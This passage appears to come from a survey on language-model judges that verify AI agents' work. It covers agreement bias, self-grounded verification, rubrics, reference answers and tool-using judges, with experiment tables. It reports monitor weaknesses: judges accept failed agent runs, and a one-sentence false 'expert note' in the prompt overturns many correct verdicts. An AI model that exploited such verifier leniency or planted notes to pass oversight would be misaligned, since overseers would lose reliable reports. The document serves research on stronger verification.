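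In a typical harmless case, the question was about the engine hours of a red boat, and the agent read the right number off the page. The judge first required a search and then required opening the listing, and the agent gave the same answer three times before the judge accepted it. In a harmful case, either Ohio or Pennsylvania was a valid answer, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to get back to the Ohio page.

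A false rejection is therefore harmless only in tasks where the agent has enough steps left to try again and its earlier actions don't make a second attempt dangerous. For example, an agent that has already paid for the right product could buy it again if the verifier tells it to complete the purchase.

### Trying again after reflection

Andrade and colleagues also let the web agent retry a task from the start. After each attempt, the judge gave a verdict, and the agent then wrote a short reflection on what had gone right or wrong. The prompt for the next attempt included this reflection.

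The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds when the benchmark's repaired scripts served as the judge. This judge was always right by definition, because the same scripts scored the agent. With the SGV judge, the success rate rose by up to 10.4 points. With the ordinary judge, the agent improved slightly and soon stopped improving.

A false acceptance may do more damage here than in live supervision. The reflection prompt gives the agent the verdict and asks for possible reasons why it achieved, or failed to achieve, the objective. After a wrongly approved attempt, the agent has to explain why it succeeded when it actually failed, and it carries that explanation into the next attempt. Andrade and colleagues saw the agent blindly agree with its earlier attempts when writing reflections, and added the question about possible reasons to make this less likely.

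## Stating what success requires before seeing the answer

In self-grounded verification (SGV), the judge describes how a task is normally done before it sees what the agent did. Andrade and colleagues introduced SGV in the paper that named agreement bias, and it was the method that helped agents most in live supervision and retries. It requires no training or labels, only one more call to the judge.

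### The two steps

1. The judge receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page or desktop, but none of the agent's actions. The prompt asks for a description of how people typically accomplish such tasks on the web or on a computer.
2. In a new call, the judge receives what an ordinary judge would get (the task, the full trajectory and the instructions) together with its own description, under the heading "General web knowledge". It writes its reasoning, a verdict and feedback for the agent.
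3. As before, a simple rule reads off the verdict, and only "success" counts as acceptance.

In slightly simplified notation,

$$k \sim P(\cdot \mid q, s_0, C_1), \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid q, \tau, k, C_2), \qquad r = h(y)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $s_0$ the starting screenshot, $k$ the description, $\tau$ the trajectory, $y$ the judge's text, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the instructions for the two steps. The first distribution is not conditioned on $\tau$, so the agent's actions can't influence the description. An ordinary judge samples only from the second distribution, without $k$.

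For the robot task, the description is a prediction of how the scene should look at the current point in time. The judge makes this prediction after seeing the starting image, then compares it with the current image.

In the deodorant case, $q$ is the request to buy the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging, and $s_0$ is the page where the agent started. The description $k$ has seven steps: find the category, search for the product, filter and sort by price, check the listings for the word "killer", open the product page if necessary, add the item to the cart, and check out. The trajectory $\tau$ contains only a search and a click that put the first result in the cart. This time the judge returned "partial success", because the agent had neither checked the packaging for the word nor sorted the results by price.

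The judge reached the right verdict but still did not mention the missing checkout, even though the description ends with checkout. An agent that followed this feedback could sort the results, pick a cheaper deodorant and stop at the cart again.

A similar task shows that a judge can notice a flaw and still accept the run. An agent was asked to buy the least expensive red blanket but put the first search result in the cart. The judge with the hand-written rubric for web tasks observed that the agent had not compared prices, yet marked the run as a success. With SGV, the judge rejected the run because of the same omission.

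### Gains across models

SGV raised the TNR of all 14 model configurations described earlier by 8 to 25 points and their accuracy by 4 to 14 points. GPT-4.1 mini gained the most on both measures. The TPR fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 configurations and rose only for o1, from 80% to 83%. The table gives the rates without and with SGV for the web and desktop runs combined. Andrade and colleagues did not calculate discrimination or the criterion, so the values in the last two columns were calculated from their published rates using the formulas in the measurement section.

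| Judge | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 → 90% | 34 → 51% | 1.34 → 1.31 | −1.08 → −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 → 92% | 40 → 65% | 1.50 → 1.79 | −1.00 → −0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 → 89% | 44 → 54% | 1.25 → 1.33 | −0.78 → −0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88% | 55 → 76% | 1.68 → 1.88 | −0.71 → −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 → 87% | 64 → 78% | 1.64 → 1.90 | −0.46 → −0.18 |
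| GPT-5 Nano | 84 → 82% | 65 → 73% | 1.38 → 1.53 | −0.30 → −0.15 |
| o4 | 88 → 86% | 71 → 82% | 1.73 → 2.00 | −0.31 → −0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 86 → 85% | 78 → 87% | 1.85 → 2.16 | −0.15 → +0.04 |

Every judge became stricter, and most also became better at telling success from failure. The exception is Flash-Lite, whose TNR rose by 17 points entirely because of a stricter threshold.

On the web runs alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's TPR fell from 90% to 84% and its TNR rose from 47% to 71%. By the same formulas, its discrimination rose from about 1.21 to 1.55 and its criterion moved from about −0.68 to −0.22. The same shift in criterion without any gain in discrimination would have given a TPR of about 79% and a TNR of about 65%. So the stricter criterion accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise in TNR. Better discrimination accounts for the rest, and it also kept TPR about five points higher than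 it would otherwise have been. At this agent's success rate of 47%, the judge's precision rose from 60% to 72%.

SGV also did better than the calibrated threshold described earlier (a TPR of 77% and a TNR of 68%), and it used only one verdict per run and no labels. Combining the two methods gave a TPR of 79% and a TNR of 78%, the most balanced result for this judge.

With SGV, 70% of the sampled verdicts on failed web runs were correct, up from 48%. Majority voting still did not help, giving a TNR of only 67%. The judge evidently accepts many of the remaining failures almost every time.

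On desktop runs of at most ten steps, the average TNR of three judges rose from 41% to 61%, so even on these short runs they still accepted nearly two in five failures.

These rates come from the benchmarks' own scripts, but SGV also helped on AgentRewardBench, where people labelled the runs. On its VisualWebArena tasks, precision rose from 73% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 86% for o4.

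### Why the two steps have to be separate

The most informative experiment changed only how the judge produced its description. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the web runs in four ways:

| Procedure | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without a description | 90% | 47% |
| Description and verdict in one response | 90% | 49% |
| Description in a separate call, using the ordinary judge's prompt | 85% | 67% |
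| Description in a separate call, with its own prompt | 84% | 71% |

When the judge writes everything in one response, it draws the description from $P(\cdot \mid q, \tau, C)$, which is conditioned on the trajectory $\tau$. Andrade and colleagues observed that the descriptions then tend to fit what is already in the prompt. For example, after reading a run that ends at the cart, a judge may describe shopping as something that ends at the cart, and the run will meet that standard.

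The candidate can therefore influence the standard as well as the judge's reading of the evidence, so asking a judge to "first state the criteria" in an ordinary prompt isn't enough. The single-response prompt already included instructions to write a detailed description and use it as a guide.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because splitting the work also gives the judge more computation and presents the description as background knowledge instead of as text the judge has just written. Extra computation is unlikely to be the main cause, since the extended reasoning mode on its own reached a TNR of only 55%. The experiment didn't include a stronger control, in which the first call is still separate but sees the trajectory.

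### Who writes the description

If SGV worked by supplying knowledge that the judge lacked, the judge's performance should rise and fall with the ability of the description's author. Andrade and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge of the web runs and varied the source of the description.

| Source of the description | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself (standard SGV) | 84% | 71% |
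| The judge itself, with more random sampling | 84% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 70% |
| The judge itself, with random noise added | 81% | 68% |
| The judge itself, with web search | 84% | 65% |
| Three descriptions by the judge | 87% | 70% |
| One each by Gemini, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 | 82% | 76% |
| No description, but web search while judging | 92% | 44% |

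Which model wrote the descriptions made little difference. GPT-5's were no more useful than the judge's own, and Flash-Lite's were almost as good. Even with all 482 failed web runs, a TNR near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so most of these differences could be chance. The judge evidently already had enough information about shopping and forums, but lacked a standard that the agent's run had not influenced.

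Combining descriptions from three model families gave the highest TNR, which Andrade and colleagues attribute to the diversity of the descriptions. But three descriptions by the same model gave about the same discrimination (1.65, against 1.62 for the mixed set), so mixing families mainly made the judge stricter.

Web search could not replace the first step. A judge that searched the web while judging had a slightly lower TNR than the ordinary judge. In the extended reasoning mode, search raised the TNR from 55% to 61% but cut the TPR from 90% to 73%, so the judge became worse at telling success from failure. This may be because a search can show how a shop works but not what the agent did there.

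The judge's tolerance for noise may come partly from the second prompt, which warns that the description can contain irrelevant information and should be used only selectively, as a guide. The only test with noisy descriptions used this prompt, so the effect of the warning is unknown.

### What a description cannot fix

Describing what success requires doesn't improve the judge's ability to perceive visual details. In one web task that involved counting red keys in an image and posting a comment, the SGV judge noticed that the agent had stopped without submitting the comment. It missed that the agent had miscounted the keys and was commenting in the wrong place. To catch the wrong location, the judge would have had to see which small button the agent had clicked.

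*OpenComputer* (2026) suggests how much perception matters when the criteria are fixed. A language-model judge and a hand-written program checked 120 desktop runs against the same checklist. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 95 runs, while the program agreed with it on 113. The program could read the exact state of each application, whereas some failed runs looked roughly correct on the screen.

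Vague tasks cause a different problem. The judge can treat a description of the usual method as a requirement, even though the user never made it one. In the Ohio-or-Pennsylvania task described earlier, the judge required a comparison across both states.

When a judge disagrees with the ground truth, it is sometimes unclear which is wrong. In another task, an agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a particular category. It bought the first search result, for $6.99, and the benchmark's script passed the run. The ordinary judge also passed it, writing that the agent had identified the cheapest option, although the agent had not compared any prices. The SGV judge rejected the run because nothing in it showed that the print was the cheapest or came from the right category.

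That rejection is reasonable if the verifier is judging the agent's method, and a developer choosing training examples might prefer it, but it is a false rejection if the verifier is judging the result. Andrade and colleagues name two main causes of the lower TPR, such lenient scripts and genuine over-strictness, but they don't report how much each contributes.

### Independent evidence from a later verifier

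None of the later work discussed here reran SGV. The closest thing to a replication is from Microsoft. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. Early versions wrote a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) and scored the agent's run in the same call. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy, or criteria that matched what the agent had done. The researchers then had the model write the rubric from the task alone, and they report that this removed the problem.

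They did not measure this change separately. They attribute about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa to better rubrics as a whole, which included several other changes. An earlier Microsoft system, described in *Fara-7B* (2025), also had a judge that read the task and trajectory together and then, in a single pass, predicted both the criteria and the points earned. *Fara-7B* reports a false positive rate of 16.7% for this judge combined with two others, so the figure doesn't show how much the single pass contributed to the errors.

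On 140 web runs, the finished Universal Verifier accepted 68% of the successful ones and rejected 99% of the failed ones. WebJudge, an older system that extracts key points from the task before judging, accepted 43% and rejected 93% with the same underlying model, GPT-5.2. However, the lead researcher had refined the new verifier over 32 experiments scored on these same runs, so its rates probably overstate its accuracy.

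A second set of 106 runs has a more serious problem, because the main results use labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's TPR was 69% and its TNR 92% by those labels, compared with 38% and 95% by the labels they had given beforehand.

Annotators changed 34 verdicts on success, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes look like real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent applied the right filters, then saw a cheaper car in the results. The annotator said they had given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct, which is much like the error SGV tries to prevent in models.

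Rosset and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the rubric. GPT-4o accepted 36% of the failed runs with its own rubric and 34% with one written by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 accepted none of them with its own rubric. This agrees with the SGV result that the model using the description matters more than the one writing it, although the set seems to contain only about 59 failed runs.

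### Criteria that are missing, invented or premature

Rosset and colleagues document several ways that writing criteria in advance can go wrong. The first is inventing requirements that the user never stated. In one example, a user asked an agent to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed, but without the three invented criteria it would have earned 5 of 6 and passed.

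Other requirements depend on facts that nobody knows in advance. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a note that no such flight was available. The Universal Verifier marks the seat price as conditional and counts it only if the screenshots show that the flight exists.

Criteria for success also don't list everything an agent might do wrong. One agent, asked to compare shipping costs for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart. A sensible rubric for a price comparison wouldn't mention this, so the Universal Verifier checks each run separately for unwanted side effects. The rubric prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) addresses a small part of this problem by allowing criteria based on likely failures, though its judge compares two answers.

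Missing criteria may be the most common problem. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own criteria chose the better answer about 58% of the time, compared with 40–47% for earlier judges. Using criteria written by people instead raised accuracy by 27 percentage points.

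People and models both wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, so hiding the answers can't explain the gap. The models missed requirements that the instruction only implied, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that models' criteria for medical answers captured some of the general intent of experts' criteria but not their clinical detail.

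A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another set of paired answers, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The figures come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), which proposes splitting broad criteria into finer ones and filtering the result.

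The harm may come partly from the judge prompt in that work, which restricts the judge to the listed criteria and excludes outside knowledge, so a mistake that no criterion covers can't count against an answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers that pass because a criterion is missing or too vague. SGV lets the judge use its own knowledge, which limits the damage from a bad description but leaves more room for leniency.

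In programming, the task description often doesn't contain enough information to write good criteria, because it may leave out interfaces and conventions that a correct change must respect. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) therefore has an agent explore the code repository before writing them. A judge then marks each criterion, weighted from 1 to 3, as met or unmet. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the repository as it stood before the task and scores each change on its own, whereas the earlier work picked the best of 16.

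Both methods give whoever writes the criteria more information about the task without revealing the candidate answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instead builds the criteria from sample responses. This need not bring the bias back if the samples exclude the candidate being judged, but criteria based on that candidate would carry the risk that Rosset's team found.

For questions with a definite answer, criteria may be of little use unless they include that answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), cheap judges graded exam answers almost exactly as expensive ones did when the rubric included the official answer. Without it, the grades became unreliable and too high, and the judge's reasoning effort began to affect them.

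## Solving the task independently and using reference answers

When a question has a definite answer, that answer is a stronger standard than a list of criteria. A judge can grade without it, work it out, or receive it from someone else. An accounting question from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. A business leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The task is to find the expense for 2023. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. Suppose a candidate answers $3,000, the amount the business paid in 2023.

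| Design | What the judge sees | How it could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-free checking | The task and the candidate | It notices that the candidate confused a payment with an expense |
| Solving first | The task alone, then the candidate beside its own answer | It works out $7,875 and sees that the answers differ |
| Supplied reference | The task, the candidate and a reference answer | It reads $7,875 and sees that the answers differ |

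Self-grounded verification lies between the first two designs, because the judge describes a successful solution in advance but doesn't produce one.

### Checking against the task alone

Reference-free checking works best when a solution is easier to check than to find. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them is trivial. The Sudoku grids described earlier are similar, as is 3SAT, another puzzle that Lu and colleagues used. In 3SAT, the solver assigns "true" or "false" to variables so that every condition in a list holds. Both puzzles can have several valid solutions, so the rules are a better standard than a single answer key.

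The design fails when the task statement leaves out something the answer must be consistent with. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

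Using a stronger judge did not make up for leaving out a claim's source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked 1,100 claims, first without the document and then with it. Their balanced accuracy was 57–59% without it and 78–80% with it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

The missing text sometimes made judges stricter rather than more lenient. On news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors without the article and 31% with it. This fits the earlier suggestion that judges of web agents rejected so many successful runs because they had no screenshots.

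Such false rejections can do harm if a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to tasks with checkable constraints, such as a required format. The answers met 84% of the constraints before revision, but only 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Telling the model to revise without any feedback gave 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed constraints gave 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the score nearly as much as one that saw neither. In the web experiments described earlier, wrongly rejected agents could usually repeat their answer until the judge accepted it, but here the model changed correct work.

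### The arithmetic of solving first

Suppose that a judge solves 70% of tasks, and that when it gets one wrong, it arrives at the candidate's wrong answer 30% of the time. It accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. Out of 100 correct candidates, it accepts the 70 whose tasks it solved. Out of 100 wrong candidates, it again solves 70 of the tasks and rejects those candidates. It fails on the other 30, and in 9 of these its mistake is the same as the candidate's. In general, if the judge solves a share $a$ of tasks and repeats a wrong answer with probability $m$,

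$$\text{false rejection} = 1-a, \qquad \text{false acceptance} = (1-a)\,m$$

The table compares this judge with a lenient one that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones.

| | Solves first | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 9% | 50% |
| False rejection | 30% | 10% |
| Discrimination $d'$ | 1.87 | 1.28 |
| Criterion $c$ | +0.41 | −0.64 |
| Precision, if half the candidates are correct | 89% | 64% |

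A judge that solves the task first is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and is also much stricter. It would be the better filter for training data, but it is not always more accurate. If more than about two thirds of the candidates are correct, the lenient judge that doesn't solve the task first makes fewer mistakes, because the strict judge's extra false rejections outnumber the false acceptances it avoids.

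The example assumes that a correct candidate and a correct judge always give the same answer. If every task had two equally good answers, and the judge and the candidate's author each picked one at random, the judge would accept only 35 of the 100 correct candidates. The false acceptance rate would stay at 9%.

It also assumes that the judge is as likely to solve a task when the author failed as when the author succeeded. The judge in the earlier example of shared mistakes solved almost as many tasks (69%), but it mostly failed where the author had failed and often gave the same wrong answer, so its false acceptance rate was 42%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar overlap in verdicts. On 92 medical verdicts that one judge got wrong, three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent.

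A judge may compare a candidate answer with its own belief even when it isn't instructed to solve the task. In a test by Kumar and colleagues on factual questions, a judge flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when it saw both the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suggest that the question triggered the judge's own belief about the answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

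### The judge's answer or an expert's

Krumdick and colleagues tested all three designs on the same candidate answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected reference answers. Six models from early 2025 or earlier answered every question. Three experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

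Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judged answers with no reference, with an answer it had written itself, or with the expert's solution. The table averages the paper's results for each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa). It separates questions the judge answered correctly as a candidate from those it got wrong.

| Task for the judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
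|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess one response | Right | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Assess one response | Wrong | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Pick the correct response of two | Right | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pick the correct response of two | Wrong | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Without an expert's solution, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. GPT-4o's kappa for single responses on these questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it had the expert's solution. Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker judge, judged the same responses better with expert solutions than GPT-4o did without them.

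Writing an answer first helped when the judge had to choose between two responses and knew the answer. It made hardly any difference to verdicts on single responses. This falls short of the worked example, but the judges here did not follow its rule of accepting only matching answers. They reasoned about the candidate and their own solution together, so the candidate could still influence them. Even without a reference, they reasoned before giving a verdict and may have solved many of the problems in the process.

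Kappas in different rows are hard to compare because kappa depends on the share of responses that are correct, and that share is probably lower on questions the judge gets wrong. This may be why GPT-4o, when given the expert's answer, appears to do better on questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59). Comparisons within a row are safer because they use the same responses.

In the same experiment, judges on average falsely accepted their own responses more often than those of other models under every reference condition. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. An expert's reference reduced both the difference and the overall error rates.

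### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers contain mistakes more often than one might hope. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. To measure the damage a bad reference can do, they compared five conditions on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

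| Reference | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was worse than none, while an irrelevant one did no clear harm. The wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct responses, because those responses didn't match the reference. A judge that faithfully followed a wrong reference would reject nearly everything and have a kappa of about zero. The judges stayed above zero because they sometimes accepted correct responses anyway. They usually did so through bad reasoning, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed, but in some cases they recognised that the reference was mistaken and overruled it.

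The checked GPT-4o answers did almost as well as the ones experts wrote, and the confidence intervals overlap. Checking a model's answer is therefore probably enough, at least for questions that a model can answer, and it should take less work than writing one.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which a judge ignores its reference answer. They replaced the correct reference answer to a factual question with a different one, and wrote one candidate answer to match each version. They told the judge to grade against the reference it was given, so it should have accepted exactly half of the candidates. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as a person who is not a footballer for a question about a goalkeeper. Others were plausible but wrong answers written by GPT-5.

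The table gives the accuracy of four of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions on which the losses were generally largest. These judges were 92–99% accurate when given the true references.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 98% |

With random replacements for the reference answers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did no better than guessing. They lost accuracy mainly by rejecting candidates that matched the replacement. When the replacement was the answer the judge itself believed, the loss nearly disappeared, so the judges evidently could follow the procedure.

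Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on another question set from 37 points to 23. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss from random replacements on three of the four sets. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are no safer. That holds for parameter count among the open models, where some larger models did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set.

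Ignoring the reference is a fault when the facts have changed since the judge was trained or when the test deliberately uses invented facts, but it helps when the reference is wrong. A judge that follows the reference as closely as GPT-5 does will repeat any mistakes in it, so checking references for errors matters more with newer judges.

### Checking one claim at a time

A biography or report contains many claims, and a judge that wrote its own version would choose different ones. It can instead turn each claim into a question and answer that. An early method of this kind comes from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A model corrects its own draft in four steps:

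1. It writes a draft, for example a list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It turns the claims in the draft into questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. (Chicago.)
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single response, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answers them all in a new call without the draft. The factored version uses a separate call for each question, and another variant adds a call that compares each answer with the draft. The model was Llama 65B, from 2023.

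| Version | Correct names in lists by birthplace | Correct names in harder lists | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 64% |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71% |

Every version with separate calls did better than the joint one. This agrees with the later finding that a judge's description of success helps only if the judge writes it before seeing the agent's run.

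Part of the improvement came from deleting names. On the lists by birthplace, all three versions lost about a third of the correct names along with most of the wrong ones. On the harder lists, separation clearly helped the model tell correct names from wrong ones. The average draft had 0.55 correct names and 4.05 wrong ones. The joint version kept 0.30 correct and 1.69 wrong names, and the factored version kept 0.52 and 1.52. These averages come from only 55 lists, whose drafts contained about 30 correct names in total.

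The form of the question also mattered. With the factored version, 22% of names on the harder lists were correct when the model was asked open questions, which contain no claim to agree with, and 19% when it was asked yes-or-no questions that contained the claim. The difference is small, but in the experiments ChatGPT also tended to agree with facts in yes-or-no questions whether they were right or wrong.

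All the answers came from the model's memory, so it could repeat a false belief no matter how many separate questions it was asked. A system that searched for information still wrote more accurate biographies when the facts were rare. Kumar and colleagues instead checked claims against the source text. A judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 91% of the errors and raised slightly more false alarms than a judge that saw the whole text, which found 93%.

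A small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another, also compared each claim with the source. It found about as many errors as the language-model judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source heavily, it performed close to chance. The error counts depend on how another model matched complaints to errors, and a stricter matching rule makes some differences between judges much smaller.

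Most of the wrong answers were internally consistent, so checking them for contradictions did not make up for lacking the source. When Kumar and colleagues added this check to a judge without the source, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge sentences from news summaries, half of them with errors, along with the article, a good human-written summary, or both.

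| What the judge had | Correct sentences accepted | Wrong sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 93% |
| Article | 69% | 84% |
| Article and reference summary | 30% | 93% |

With the reference summary alone, the judge accepted only 15% of the correct sentences. Two good summaries of the same article include different facts, so a true sentence may have no match in the reference. The judge apparently treated a missing match as an error, even when the article it was given supported the sentence. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, but it was stable over three runs.

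On questions with a single answer, the same researchers found the opposite. Balanced accuracy was 65% without help, 85% with background knowledge and 92% with the reference answer. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct candidate answer repeats it.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* found the same split for judges that choose between answers. On JudgeBench, whose questions have definite answers, 11 of 14 small decision models reached 90–93% accuracy when given a reference answer, which was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. On a test set for following precise instructions, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

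A checked reference is therefore the best choice for short factual or numerical answers. If nobody can supply one, it is worth trying to have the judge solve the task first, provided it is accurate on that kind of task and a program or strict rule compares the two answers. Answers to puzzles with several solutions need to be checked against the puzzle's rules, and each claim in a summary needs to be checked against the source. For instructions with many good responses, a checklist works better than a reference answer.

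Reference answers are harder to apply to essays and legal opinions, which can be wrong but have no single right version. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses a reference solution but lets the judges credit different wording and equivalent arguments. Three judges from different developers grade each essay, and the median is the final grade. The benchmark also includes three control answers for every case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the last two a good grade is too lenient, and this check requires no new human labels.

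## Tools, evidence rules and instructions to doubt

Many agent tasks have no answer key. The result is a changed database or a set of moved files, and a judge that only reads the agent's account cannot verify much of that account. A judge with tools can query the database, list the files or run the program.

OpenAI's experience with code review suggests that giving a judge tools can make it better, not just stricter. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a GPT-5 reviewer. One saw only the changed lines, while the other could search the whole repository and run code. The reviewer with tools caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, whereas a stricter threshold alone would have increased false alarms.

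The web-search test showed that not every tool helps. Checking programs can also fail, by rejecting every candidate for their task. In *VerifierBench*, where models wrote the checking programs, 88–96% of the false rejections came from programs that did this. In one batch, they made up about a third of the 222 programs. Running each program on a single correct candidate would expose them.

### A false note from an expert

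Brown and colleagues tested whether judges with tools stick to their findings when contradicted. Their five datasets covered database tasks, file tasks, web research, work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each of four judges assessed about 980 agent runs three times, and its majority verdict on each run counted. Each judge then assessed the runs three more times with the false expert's note described earlier added to its prompt. This one-sentence note contradicted the judge's first verdict by claiming either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet. The datasets' own checks supplied the ground truth.

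The table shows what the note did to correct and wrong verdicts. The two middle columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
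| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

The headline figure of 40% matches Opus 4.7's average when all five datasets are weighted equally. Individual results ranged from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs) to 77% (Qwen3-235B on databases, 36 of 47 verdicts). If the note had appeared only where the judge was right, Opus 4.7 would have fallen from most accurate to least accurate, at 47%.

When a note came from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished, it still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

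The judges did give some weight to their own evidence. In 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, they reversed a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their correct ones when given the note. That may be partly because the runs a judge gets wrong are less clear-cut. The experiment shows that tools don't prevent deference, but it can't show how much tools reduce it, because all the judges had them.

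### Notes of failure and notes of success

Deference to an outside opinion is not agreement bias, and the direction of the damage makes the difference plain:

| Dataset | Correct approvals overturned by a note of failure | Correct rejections overturned by a note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
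| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

If judges had a general lean toward "yes", the first four datasets should show the opposite result. The judge from the measurement section has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50%. Moving its threshold 0.64 standard deviations toward rejection would overturn 18% of its correct approvals. Moving it the same distance toward acceptance would overturn 48% of its correct rejections, because so many failed runs lie just below the threshold.

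So either these judges had no strong lean toward acceptance, or a note saying a run failed sways a judge more than a note saying it succeeded. The reported accuracies don't show which is true. The second is plausible because a long run nearly always contains some debatable detail that a judge can call a defect, whereas to approve a failed run, the judge has to explain away a failure it has already found.

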